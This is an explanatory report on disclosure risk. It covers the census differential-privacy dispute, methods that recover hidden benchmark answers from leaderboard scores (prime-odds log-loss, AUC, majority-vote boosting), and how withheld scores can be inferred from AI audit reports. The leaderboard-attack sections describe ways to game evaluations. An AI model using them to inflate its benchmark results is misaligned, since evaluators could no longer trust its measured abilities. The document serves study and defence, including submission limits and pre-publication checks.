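Bureau leaders said in Boston that they were not discontinuing any product because of the order, while APDU expects necessary rural data to disappear. Both could be right, because a series can keep its name but contain far fewer figures. Brookings' more neutral guide, *What's the noise?*, reports the critics' view that the choice was never between noisy data and perfectly accurate data. Without noise, the figures that remain may be closer to the confidential file, but the Bureau may have no safe way to publish the rest under the statutes.

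Critics also object to how the Department adopted the order. Dwork writes that it bypassed procedures required by law. Quinterno reports that the Department considers the ban a policy choice it can make internally, even though changes of method normally go through expert and public review. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the Department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts, according to Brookings. The published order contains no assessment of how much accuracy users would gain or how much detail they would lose.

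Hart also notes that the Bureau has not said what will replace the privacy-loss budget as a measure of risk. With coarsening and suppression, the risk depends on how the published figures overlap, as it did with the four firms. Before each release, the Bureau would have to look for sets of underlying values that fit both the planned figures and everything already published from the same data, and cut more detail if it found too few.

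### Citizenship, redistricting and the courts

Opposition to noise began well before the order. In 2021 Alabama sued the Commerce Department, arguing that differential privacy would interfere with redrawing political maps. Talking Points Memo reports that a federal court dismissed the case without prejudice, which left the state free to sue again.

Some of the later opposition concerns citizenship. In August 2025 the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, published a guide to differential privacy. Dwork quotes its complaint that, even if the census asked about citizenship, noise would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". She replies that the Census Act requires the Bureau to hide that status. Her reply to the think tank is strong, but the order doesn't mention citizenship. John Abowd, the Bureau's former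 chief scientist, told Talking Points Memo that the real reason for the order was the wish for citizenship data by block. The Department did not answer the outlet's questions, and other experts gave different explanations.

In October, Hardy (2026) reported in *Counted* that the budget office was reviewing a proposal to add a citizenship question to the 2030 census. A table of citizenship by block could reveal a resident's citizenship, which is far more damaging to expose than race, so an error by the Bureau in choosing what to group or withhold could do more harm.

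The most recent lawsuit began in Florida in September 2025. The plaintiffs, who include two Republican groups and a member of Congress, challenged both differential privacy and imputation, which means filling in people the census failed to reach. Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* records that the court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. They filed a new complaint two weeks later, and on 7 July the court dismissed it for lack of standing, because they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. As an alternative ground, the court again held that they were too late.

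The appeal to the Supreme Court is mainly about imputation. America First Legal's *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), filed for the plaintiffs, argues that the Bureau added at least 10.9 million people by statistical inference and still undercounted Florida by about 760,000, which deprived the state of a House seat. Noise could not have caused this, because the Bureau added none to the state totals. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* asks the Court to uphold the dismissal, so the administration that banned noise is also defending the 2020 count. The Supreme Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) listed the case for the justices' conference of 13 November and showed no ruling by 28 November.

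Neither outcome would settle whether the Bureau may use noise, because the questions both sides put to the Court are about standing, time limits and imputation. The plaintiffs had also asked for a ban on differential privacy in the 2030 census, and the Commerce Department ordered one a month before they lost in court.

### Delayed surveys and the 2030 tables

Data users felt the first effects within two months. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) gave a release date for its national income and poverty figures but none for the 2025 results of the American Community Survey. These one-year results cover places with more than 65,000 residents and normally appear in September. In a notice quoted by The Census Project (2026), a coalition of organisations that use census data, the Bureau said the release date was "being determined" while it assessed the order. IHEP (2026) reports that it and more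 than 100 other organisations wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 4 September about the indefinite delay, which they attributed directly to the order.

Quinterno thought the Bureau would probably also delay the five-year results, which normally appear in December and cover places of every size. Even if they came out on time, they would probably mix data protected under the old and new rules. The Bureau doesn't expect a five-year file that fully complies with the order until 2029.

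For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release a demonstration product, a trial set of tables for users to comment on, in mid-2027. According to Hart's report, the release will come in mid-to-late 2027 and the comments will inform decisions in 2028. The order doesn't prevent the Bureau from publishing exact block populations, as it did in 2010, but the more exact figures it keeps, the more it will have to cut elsewhere. Mapmakers want exact block counts by race, and school districts want children's ages in single years. Both kinds of figures helped make the 2010 reconstruction possible. Once the trial tables are published, anyone with a solver will be able to check how many sets of records fit them.

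## Recovering hidden test answers from reported scores

Organisers of machine-learning tests often keep the correct answers secret. Competitors submit predictions, and a server checks them against the answers and returns a score. Like a census count, the score is a statistic computed from confidential data. Unlike a census user, a competitor can design a submission so that its score reveals some of the answers.

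### Odds that are prime numbers

Many competitions ask for probabilities and grade them by log-loss. For each of the N items, the server takes the probability that the competitor gave to the correct answer, and multiplies these probabilities together:

log-loss = −(1/N) × ln(product of the probabilities given to the correct answers).

A fully confident and correct submission scores 0, and one that says 50% to every yes-or-no item scores 0.69.

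*On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a single exact log-loss score can reveal every answer on a test. The first method used pairs of primes that differ by two. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gave a simpler version that works with any distinct primes.

The attacker thinks of each prediction as odds. Odds of 2 mean that "yes" is twice as likely as "no", so "yes" gets a probability of 2/3 and "no" gets 1/3. On a test with three items, the attacker could use odds of 2, 3 and 5:

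| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability of "yes" | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| Probability of "no" | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Both probabilities for an item have the same denominator. The numerator is the prime if the correct answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". When the server multiplies the three probabilities, the denominators always give 3 × 4 × 6, or 72, and the numerators give the product of the primes for the "yes" items. Rearranging the definition of log-loss gives

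product of the "yes" primes = 72 × e^(−3 × log-loss).

If the server returns 0.658, the right-hand side is 10. The only primes that multiply to 10 are 2 and 5, so items 1 and 3 are "yes" and item 2 is "no". Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so different answer keys always produce different scores.

Even rounding the score to one decimal place does not hide the answers to a test this short, because the eight possible answer keys still give eight different scores, from 0.3 to 1.4. But each extra item doubles the number of possible keys, and their scores soon become too close to distinguish. The 2021 experiments used ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 15 significant digits. In them, one score reliably revealed up to 10 answers, and the method failed completely for more than 47 answers.

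An attacker can get around this by giving most items odds of 1. Such an item contributes a probability of 1/2 whatever its answer, so the score varies only with the answers to the few items with prime odds. Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all 25,000 hidden labels in a collection of film reviews, using one submission for every five reviews.

### Fourth place without a classifier

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes an earlier attack of this kind that succeeded in a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests with prizes. Whitehill and the other contestants had to sort 512 cervical scans into three categories. Each contestant could make up to five submissions a day, and Kaggle returned each submission's log-loss on all 512 scans.

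Whitehill recovered the labels without training a classifier or even downloading the scans. In each submission, he gave most scans a probability of 1/3 for every category, so they contributed a known amount to the score. He gave up to six others probabilities spaced so that different sets of labels would produce different scores. Six scans have 3⁶, or 729, possible sets of labels, and a computer checked which set would have produced the returned score. Fewer than 100 submissions revealed all 512 labels, and Whitehill reached fourth place out of 848 with a log-loss of 0.00000.

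The final ranking used a larger test set, in which these 512 scans made up a quarter. Whitehill guessed 1/3 for the rest and fell to 225th place. Kaggle normally ranks contestants this way. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a public leaderboard, visible during the contest, and a private one that uses different test items and stays hidden until the end. This protects the prize, but an attacker can still learn the answers behind the public scores.

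An attacker can recover most of the answers even without knowing which items count towards the public score. Whitehill simulated a server that scored a fixed set of 512 out of 2,048 items without revealing which ones. With scores to five decimal places, the attack got 93.6% of the labels right. Rounding scores to one decimal place gave more protection, reducing accuracy to 38.8%, not much better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

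### Attacks on noisy scores and rankings

Random errors in the scores make the attack slower but do not stop it. Suppose a log-loss on three items may be wrong by up to 0.1. The attacker can give "yes" odds of about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, whose natural logarithms are 1, 2 and 4. The logarithms for the "yes" items then add up to a different whole number for every answer key. A sum of 5, for instance, means that only the first and third answers are "yes". Log-loss divides this sum by three, so the scores for any two keys differ by at least 0.33, and the attacker can still tell them apart despite errors of up to 0.1.

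The logarithm has to double with each item, so the twentieth item would need a logarithm above 500,000. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that any attack using a single score needs this kind of growth. Competition servers also often refuse probabilities below 10⁻¹⁵, which would limit this example to six items. The attacker therefore has to work on a few items at a time again. In the 2021 experiments, one score revealed all the answers for up to 12 items at a noise scale of 0.01, and for up to 6 items at a scale of 1. With enough submissions, the attack recovered every answer at all the noise levels tested.

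Scores that measure only ranking can leak answers too. The AUC (area under the curve) is the share of all pairs of one "yes" item and one "no" item in which the competitor gave the "yes" item the higher probability. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example in which a competitor assigns four items probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and gets an AUC of 0.75. Four items form four such pairs if two are "yes" and two are "no", and three pairs if only one item differs from the rest. Only four pairs can give 0.75, so there must be two "yes" items and two "no" items, with one pair in the wrong order. The only answer key that fits is yes, no, yes, no.

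With 100 items, an AUC reveals some answers only if the competitor's ranking is already very good. Suppose the competitor knows there are 55 "yes" items and 45 "no" items, which form 2,475 pairs, and gets an AUC of 0.985. About 37 pairs are then in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked items were a "yes", at least 39 "no" items would rank above it, creating more wrong pairs than the AUC allows. All seven must therefore be "no", and by similar reasoning the 17 highest must be "yes". The other 76 answers remain uncertain. Whitehill also proves that for any AUC strictly between 0 and 1, the number of answer keys that fit it can grow exponentially with the length of the test, so a single AUC is unlikely to determine a long key.

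### How much an accuracy score can reveal

Plain accuracy, the share of items answered correctly, reveals much less about the answer key than log-loss does. A test of 200 yes-or-no items has 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200 correct, so each score carries at most log₂(201), or about 7.65, bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The key contains 200 bits, so an attacker needs at least 27 scores (200/7.65 ≈ 26.1, rounded up) to be sure of recovering any possible key. A log-loss between 0 and 35, given to five decimal places, has about 3.5 million possible values and can carry nearly 22 bits.

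Recovering the answers in 27 submissions would require all 201 possible scores to be equally likely each time. Random submissions nearly always score close to 100, so each provides only about 4.9 bits of information, and the attacker would need at least 42 of them. A slower method always works and takes 200 submissions. The attacker first answers "yes" to everything, then changes one answer at a time to "no" and sees whether the score rises or falls. The first score gives the total number of "yes" answers in the key, so the attacker can work out the last answer without testing it.

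An attacker can also improve a score without recovering the whole key. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attacker who submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Each sheet kept agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions on a test of n items, the final sheet beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n).

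In the simulation, the leaderboard calculated scores from 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden answers. The attacker's reported score rose well above chance, while accuracy on the other 8,000 items stayed near 50%. The attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000, so rounding scores to five decimal places does not prevent it. The attack fits the pattern of the Dinur–Nissim theorems because each accuracy score is a count that depends on which items the attacker marked "yes".

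### Defences that report less

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a competitor can see only about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. They also used 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest to test a version that sets the margin automatically, and the ranking hardly changed.

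The Ladder protects the leaderboard's accuracy better than it protects the answer key. It always reports the first score, which can reveal several answers at once if it is a detailed log-loss. Its simplest form assumes that each competitor has only one account. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

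*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses differential privacy to build a reusable holdout, a hidden dataset that an analyst can consult many times to check whether results from a separate training set hold more generally. For each question, the algorithm compares the answers from the two datasets. If they agree to within a threshold such as 0.01, plus some noise, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they don't, it returns the holdout answer with noise and subtracts one from a budget. It stops answering once the budget reaches zero.

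The algorithm can check an enormous number of results, as long as few of them fail. But because of the theorem's large constants, guaranteeing that 1,000 answers stay within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability, while allowing for up to nine failures, would take a holdout of about 17 million items. Much smaller sets may work in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this accuracy for a benchmark with a few hundred questions.

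Reporting several scores per submission weakens the Ladder's protection. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, each covering several tasks. The attacker repeatedly combined two real models, using a random rule to decide which should answer each question, and then took a majority vote among the successful rules. When the leaderboard reported only new overall records, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard reported task scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

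These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They cite reassuring evidence from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, in which Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little severe overfitting. That evidence comes from competitors who were mostly trying to solve the task and from leaderboards with a single score.

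### How current benchmarks limit submissions

Several recent benchmarks rely on simpler rules. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) presents a physics test with 70 private answers. Its server accepts only complete sets of answers, returns only the overall accuracy and allows each account ten submissions in 24 hours. A user could still check a single answer by making the other 69 deliberately wrong, and could check one answer to each challenge in a week. But this reveals only whether the user's own answers are right. Because the correct answers are mostly long numbers or formulas, ruling out one guess reveals almost nothing about them, whereas ruling out one answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the correct one.

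Per-account limits also work only if people don't open extra accounts. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports that some competitors in a series of image-recognition contests seemed to be doing this, but the organisers could not prove it and took no action. Scores accumulate even without cheating. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize, a contest based on reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The prize's organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

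Other benchmarks control how people submit or what they see:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| *BatchBench* (2026) | Classifying cell images | Entrants submit public code, which the server runs on private images; scores appear after a manual evaluation |
| *NitiBench+* (2026) | Thai legal questions | The leaderboard's questions stay unpublished, and 672 reserve items can replace them if they leak |
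| *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) | Images, audio and video | Answers stay private, and experts check a result before it goes on the leaderboard |

The Russian benchmark privately shows submitters their results before any expert check. The check protects the public ranking, but someone can still use the scores to learn the answers. BatchBench reports accuracy on three subsets as well as overall, which gives an attacker more information per submission. However, its public code and manual evaluation would make thousands of strange submissions hard to hide.

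### Choosing the submission

Whitehill could carry out the attack on the cervical scans without seeing any of them, but had to know how many there were and keep them in the same order, so that a probability in the tenth row always referred to the same scan. Whitehill also chose the probabilities and saw the score for each submission before preparing the next. The attacks that use accuracy scores work the same way. The AUC examples need only one score and no specially chosen predictions, but the competitor still knows which probability went with which item.

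In an audit, the evaluator picks the questions, runs the models and decides which scores to publish. A reader of the finished report usually doesn't know what a model answered on each item, and can't submit a different set of answers to see how the score changes.

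## Withheld figures in AI audit reports

The printed scores in an audit report may be enough for a reader to work out one that the developer left out, even though the reader can't choose the questions or resubmit the answers. Scores on the same test items limit each other's possible values, just as tables about the same residents do. Most of the tests below are invented and cover harmless subjects, and the real reports are named.

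### The score that the others give away

Suppose a developer tests a model's knowledge of gardening with 200 questions in five subtasks of 40. The report leaves out the score on pests:

| Subtask | Published score | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | 70% | 28 of 40 |
| Seeds | 55% | 22 of 40 |
| Pruning | 80% | 32 of 40 |
| Watering | 65% | 26 of 40 |
| Pests | Withheld | ? |
| Whole test | 62% | 124 of 200 |

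The four published subtasks account for 108 of the 124 correct answers. The model therefore got 16 of the 40 pest questions right, or 40%.

Rounding hides little of this. If 62% is a rounded figure, the model got between 123 and 125 questions right, including 15 to 17 of the pest questions. (It can be 17 only if the developer's software rounds 62.5% down to 62%, as some software does.) Averaging over several runs hides a bit more. With five runs, the model makes 200 attempts at each subtask, so a whole percentage no longer determines the exact number of successes. The pests score could then be anything from 35.5% to 44.5%.

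Subtraction gives the right answer only if all the scores come from the same version of the model, and in real reports they may not. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and reported the highest score on each test. If a developer did this for every gardening subtask, the four published scores might come from four snapshots, and perhaps no snapshot got all 108 of those questions right. Subtracting 108 from the best snapshot's total of 124 would then give only a minimum of 16 correct pest answers for that snapshot.

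The missing figure can also be an error rate rather than a subtask score. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes software for checking published results, gives the example of a test with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, an accuracy of 0.8464 and a sensitivity (the share of positive items that the model catches) of 0.81. If the model were a spam filter and its maker didn't say how often it blocks genuine messages, readers could work that out from these figures. An accuracy of 0.8464 on 1,100 messages means 931 correct decisions. The filter caught 81 of the 100 spam messages, so the other 850 correct decisions were genuine messages that it let through. It wrongly blocked the remaining 150 genuine messages.

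### Working out how many items a test had

These calculations need the number of items. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish it, but they find that many reports lack basic details of how the tests were run. Readers can sometimes work out the number from the scores. On a test with fewer than 20 items, a score of 42.9% can only be 3 out of 7 or 6 out of 14. If another model scored 64.3% on the same test, the test must have 14 items, because 9 out of 14 is 64.3% and no score out of 7 rounds to that.

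In *The GRIM test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means), Brown and Heathers (2016) used the same arithmetic to look for mistakes in psychology papers. If 52 people each give a whole-number rating, the total must also be a whole number. A mean of 6.28 would need a total of about 326.6, but the nearest possible totals, 326 and 327, give means of 6.27 and 6.29. So either the reported mean or the number of people is wrong. Of the 71 papers they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible mean.

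A score reveals more when it is reported to more decimal places. With one decimal place, some percentages are impossible on a test of up to about 1,000 items. For example, no model can score 29.1% on 847 items, because 246 correct answers give 29.0% and 247 give 29.2%. A reader who knows the size of such a test can work out the exact number of correct answers from the score. Finding the size from the score is much harder, because around half of all test sizes near 500 fit any given score.

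Developers round scores differently, and the same developer may change its rounding from one report to the next. For a virology test with images, Anthropic's April card gives scores to three decimal places, such as 0.574 for Mythos Preview. Its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives them to two, such as 0.58. On a test of 300 items taken once, a score with three decimal places matches at most one possible number of correct answers, while a score with two decimal places matches three.

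A published margin of error can also reveal the size of a test. For a single run of pass-or-fail items, the usual standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / N),

where p is the score and N is the number of items. A score of 60% with a standard error of 7 percentage points implies about 49 items. Since the 7 is probably rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 43 to 57, but the score itself may then rule out some of these.

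This kind of inference is easy to get wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on smell, where a critic found several means that looked impossible. The experimenters replied that each participant's score was an average of two or three ratings, so the critic should have multiplied the number of participants by two or three. With that correction, some of the means became possible. Repeated runs of an AI test also make more averages possible. If the 42.9% above were an average over ten runs, it could also come from a 17-item test, with 73 successes in 170 attempts.

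### Trials with few participants

Some audits include uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model's help. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial that randomly assigned beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% in the other group. From these percentages alone, a reader who knew that the groups were as equal in size as possible and had fewer than 100 people each could work out both group sizes. The only pair that fits is 77 people with four successes in the AI group and 76 people with five in the other.

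Many uplift trials are much smaller, because they need skilled participants for days. Of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial only for Anthropic, with groups of 8 to 10 people. With so few participants, a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) can reveal every individual score.

Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, in *Recovering data from summary statistics*, present a method for this called SPRITE. It starts with any set of scores that has the right mean, then repeatedly raises one score and lowers another until the standard deviation is also right. Suppose eight people each plan a vegetable garden, an expert grades the plans from 0 to 4 in whole points, and the report gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The grades must add up to 12:

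| Step | Grades | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 1.2 |
| Raise a 0 and lower a 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.9 |
| Raise a 0 and lower a 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 |

No other set of grades fits, so readers can work out the full list from the two published numbers. The list has no names, but a participant can find their own grade in it and learn how everyone else did as a group.

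The method can also reveal a detail that a paper left out. Heathers and colleagues examined a study in which 45 schoolchildren took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with a standard deviation of 19.9. Every solution SPRITE found included at least one child who took 41 carrots or more. A later correction explained that these were matchstick carrots, each a quarter of a whole carrot.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is a real report that nearly reveals individual results. In one trial, biologists each wrote a laboratory protocol, and the model wrote five on its own. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. For the model's five protocols, the card reports a mean of 4.0 critical failures and a range of 3 to 5. If each protocol has a whole number of failures, the total is 20, and the individual counts must be either 3, 4, 4, 4, 5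 or 3, 3, 4, 5, 5. Publishing the standard deviation would have revealed which list is right, because it is 0.7 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

The card reveals less about the twelve people who had the model's help. Their mean was 4.3, so their failures add up to 52, or to 51 if the developer rounded 4.25 up. Many thousands of lists fit that mean. But the developer also wrote in the card that the best protocol had two failures and that all but two participants had at least four. That sentence reduces the possible lists to 63 if both exceptions were in this group, or to 18 if one of them was the best participant in the group using an older model.

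SPRITE finds some of the datasets that fit but may miss others, so its results do not prove what the real data were. Other programs, such as the software package *unsum*, list every dataset that fits. In an example from *unsum*, 130 people answered on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.9. These figures fit 5,359 datasets, but the datasets have a lot in common. On average across these datasets, 67 people chose 1 and 48 chose 5, so a reader can tell that opinion was sharply divided without knowing which dataset is real.

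Readers can use charts to recover figures that the text leaves out. *StochIKM* (2026) rebuilds individual patients' records from the survival curves in published medical trials. It reads the curve from the image, then searches for a set of patients that matches the curve and the printed summaries and number of patients remaining at each stage. If small reading errors leave no exact match, it loosens the limits one level at a time. The same approach can be used on bars and error bars in a system card. Some charts need no reconstruction, such as the one in Anthropic's September card that plots its expert testers' ratings as one dot per expert.

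### Breakdowns by topic, difficulty and format

A developer may publish every subtask score but want to keep the results on individual items secret, for instance because the items are reusable. Overlapping breakdowns of the scores could reveal those results, much as overlapping census tables can reveal individual records. Each item has a topic, a difficulty and a format, just as each resident has an age, a sex and a race.

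Imagine a nature quiz with eight questions, one for each combination of topic (birds or trees), difficulty (easy or hard) and format (multiple-choice or written). The report gives six scores:

| Breakdown | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Birds, 4 of 4 | Trees, 1 of 4 |
| Difficulty | Easy, 3 of 4 | Hard, 2 of 4 |
| Format | Multiple-choice, 3 of 4 | Written, 2 of 4 |

The model got all the bird questions right. Two of those were easy and two were hard, so the third easy pass must be a tree question. Two of the bird questions were multiple-choice, so the third multiple-choice pass must also be a tree question. The model got only one tree question right, so it was the easy multiple-choice one. A reader now knows the results of all eight questions.

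The perfect score on birds makes this possible, much as zeros do in census tables. If the model had scored two out of four in every row and column of the breakdown, eight different grids of passes and failures would fit those scores, and no single result would be certain.

More detailed breakdowns let readers work out more of the withheld results. Suppose the report also gives scores for pairs of characteristics, such as easy bird questions, written bird questions and hard written questions. Each of these scores covers two items. Changing one result without changing any score would require the opposite change in the other item of each of its pairs, then in their partners, until all eight results had changed. This is possible only if passes and failures alternate perfectly across the grid, as they do in two of the 256 possible grids. The published scores completely determine the other 254.

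On a longer test, most combinations contain several items, so a breakdown reveals less about each item. But a combination that contains only one item can still expose the result for that item. Suppose a 60-question test has 12 hard questions, 11 of them multiple-choice and one written. If the model got 5 of the 12 hard questions right and 5 of the 11 hard multiple-choice questions right, it failed the hard written question.

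Corrections to a test can reveal a model's result on a single question in the same way. If a developer drops one faulty question from a test of 50 and the model's score falls from 62% to 61.2%, the model got that question right, because its score went from 31 of 50 to 30 of 49. If the model had got it wrong, the score would have risen to 63.3%.

Subtracting a figure in one card from a figure in another gives information about the items only if nothing else about the test changed. In its September card, for example, Anthropic reports that it updated the virology test with images, and gives two older models' scores on both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59.

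The same card has a real example of an overlapping breakdown. One automated test marks the model's designs for ten pathogens on five criteria, giving a grid of 50 results with one row per pathogen. Mythos 5.1 got full marks on two criteria, presumably for all ten pathogens, and met all five criteria for one pathogen. Together, those facts fill in 23 of the 50 results. But the rows have no names, so the reader can't tell which pathogen met all five criteria.

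### Second blanks and score ranges

The developer of the gardening test could protect the pests score by withholding a second score, as agencies do with complementary suppression. If the report also omits watering, the three remaining subtasks account for 82 of the 124 correct answers. The other 42 belong to pests and watering together, so the pests score could be anywhere from 2 to 40 out of 40. However, readers also lose the watering score, which nobody needed to hide. The protection also depends on the scores. If the model had got 78 of the 80 pests and watering questions right, a reader would know that it got at least 38 on pests.

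Replacing exact scores with ranges still leaves some information in every row. Suppose the report keeps the exact overall score but gives the four subtask scores as 40–59%, 60–79% or 80–100%. Those four subtasks could then account for between 96 and all 124 of the correct answers, which leaves between 0 and 28 for pests, a score of up to 70%.

A developer can choose ranges that keep the most important information. In a sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a higher score calls for more testing, so a reader told only "below 60%" would still know which applies. But a range hides changes within it. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable. On the second task, Mythos Preview scored 0.94 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.87, so reporting only "above 0.80" would have hidden a noticeable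 drop. The developer could still show the exact scores to an independent body, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for other sensitive details.

### Why noise costs so much on a short test

Differential privacy would protect every item's results without anyone having to look for dangerous combinations of figures, but at this scale the noise it adds would make the scores much less accurate. Suppose a report compares 20 models on the same 50 items, and the developer wants to limit what the scores reveal about any one item.

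Replacing one item could change every model's result on it, so each of the 20 scores could move by one item. The sensitivity of the whole set of scores is therefore 20. For an epsilon of 1, the Laplace mechanism needs noise with a scale of

20 / 1 = 20 items,

or 40 percentage points on a test of 50. The chance that the noise moves a given score by more than 40 points in either direction is e^(−1), about 37%. A model that really scored 60% could easily appear to score 20% or 100%. By comparison, the ordinary sampling error on a 50-item test is only about 7 points.

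Breakdowns make this worse. If the report also gives every model's score by topic, difficulty and format, each item counts towards four scores per model, and the sensitivity rises to 80. The noise scale is then larger than the number of items in the test.

An audit has no large totals, like a county's population, in which the noise would be negligible. The developer would need a test of 2,000 items for a noise scale of 20 items to equal one percentage point. If the developer published only one model's score, with no breakdowns, the scale on the 50-item test would be 2 points, but readers usually want to compare models. The bell-shaped noise used for the 2020 census grows more slowly as more scores are published, but at this level of protection it would still hide most differences between 20 models on such a short test.

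Most audits also don't need this much protection. A developer usually wants to protect a few particular figures and can check those directly.

### Checking a draft with a solver

The developer can attack its own report before publishing it. It lists every figure in the draft as a constraint, along with the number of items, the rounding and any statements in the text such as "all but two". It then uses a solver to find the lowest and highest possible values of each figure it means to withhold. In the gardening report with a rounded overall score, the withheld score must be between 15 and 17 out of 40. If the developer had decided in advance that a withheld score must have a range of at least 20 items, this draft would fail. If the developer also left out the watering score, the possible values would run from 1 to 40 and the draft would pass.

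With a few hundred items, this problem is far smaller than the census reconstruction, and much of the software already exists. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) gives methods for checking whether any combination of right and wrong answers could produce a set of published scores. For trials with human participants, *Package {unsum}* (2026) describes a function that counts the datasets that fit a given mean and standard deviation, without listing them.

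The developer shouldn't rely on the number of solutions alone, because thousands of solutions could all give the same value for the figure it wants to hide. The range of possible values for that figure is a better measure. Even a wide range can mislead if most of the solutions fall in one part of it, or if a reader has good reason to expect a particular value, for example because the previous model scored 40% on the same subtask.

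The check must also include what others have published. McCaslin and colleagues judge each report on its own, which makes sense for assessing clarity, but a reader can combine the report with earlier system cards, outside evaluators' reports and the paper that introduced the test. A subtask score missing from one of these documents may be easy to calculate from another.

The solver is useful even to a developer with nothing to hide, because if it finds no solution, at least one number in the draft is wrong. Heathers and colleagues found such an inconsistency in a study of comfort food. The study reported that men rated steak 3.2 out of 5 on average and that 77% of them rated it 4 or 5. Even if all of those men had chosen 4 and the rest had chosen 1, the average would have been about 3.3.

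A solver can't recover material that no score depends on, such as withheld text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the evaluation group read a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages redacted from the public version.

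## Withheld hazard details in AI audit reports

Most hazard details withheld from an AI audit report cannot be reconstructed from its published scores. Someone who worked out every pass and fail in the audit would still not have the dangerous procedure, test question or software flaw that the developer left out. Readers could still infer a detail if it is simple enough to deduce from a score, or if the text around the scores contains clues.

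### The census conditions applied to a procedure

The reconstruction of the 2010 census worked because five conditions held:

1. The secret was a variable in the records. Each record had an entry for race, for example.
2. The Bureau computed the published statistics from that variable.
3. It published enough statistics to leave one solution, or several very similar ones, on most blocks.
4. The attacker knew the schema, and so knew which people each count included.
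5. The attacker could check the answer by searching for a different set of records that also fitted the tables. (This confirms only what is in the swapped file.)

Suppose a developer asks a model how to repair an antique clock, and a grader passes the model's 600 words of instructions. The file behind the published scores records the item's number, the model's name and the pass, but not the instructions. Even if the developer keeps the instructions in that file, any other passing answer would produce the same published figures, because the scores depend only on the grade.

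Publishing more scores doesn't change this. Each new census table counts the same residents in a different way, so it can rule out some of the remaining solutions, but scores for a hundred more models would describe a hundred other answers. A pass or fail also carries at most one bit of information. The instructions have about 3,000 letters, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a reader would need something like 3,000 well-chosen yes-or-no facts to determine the text.

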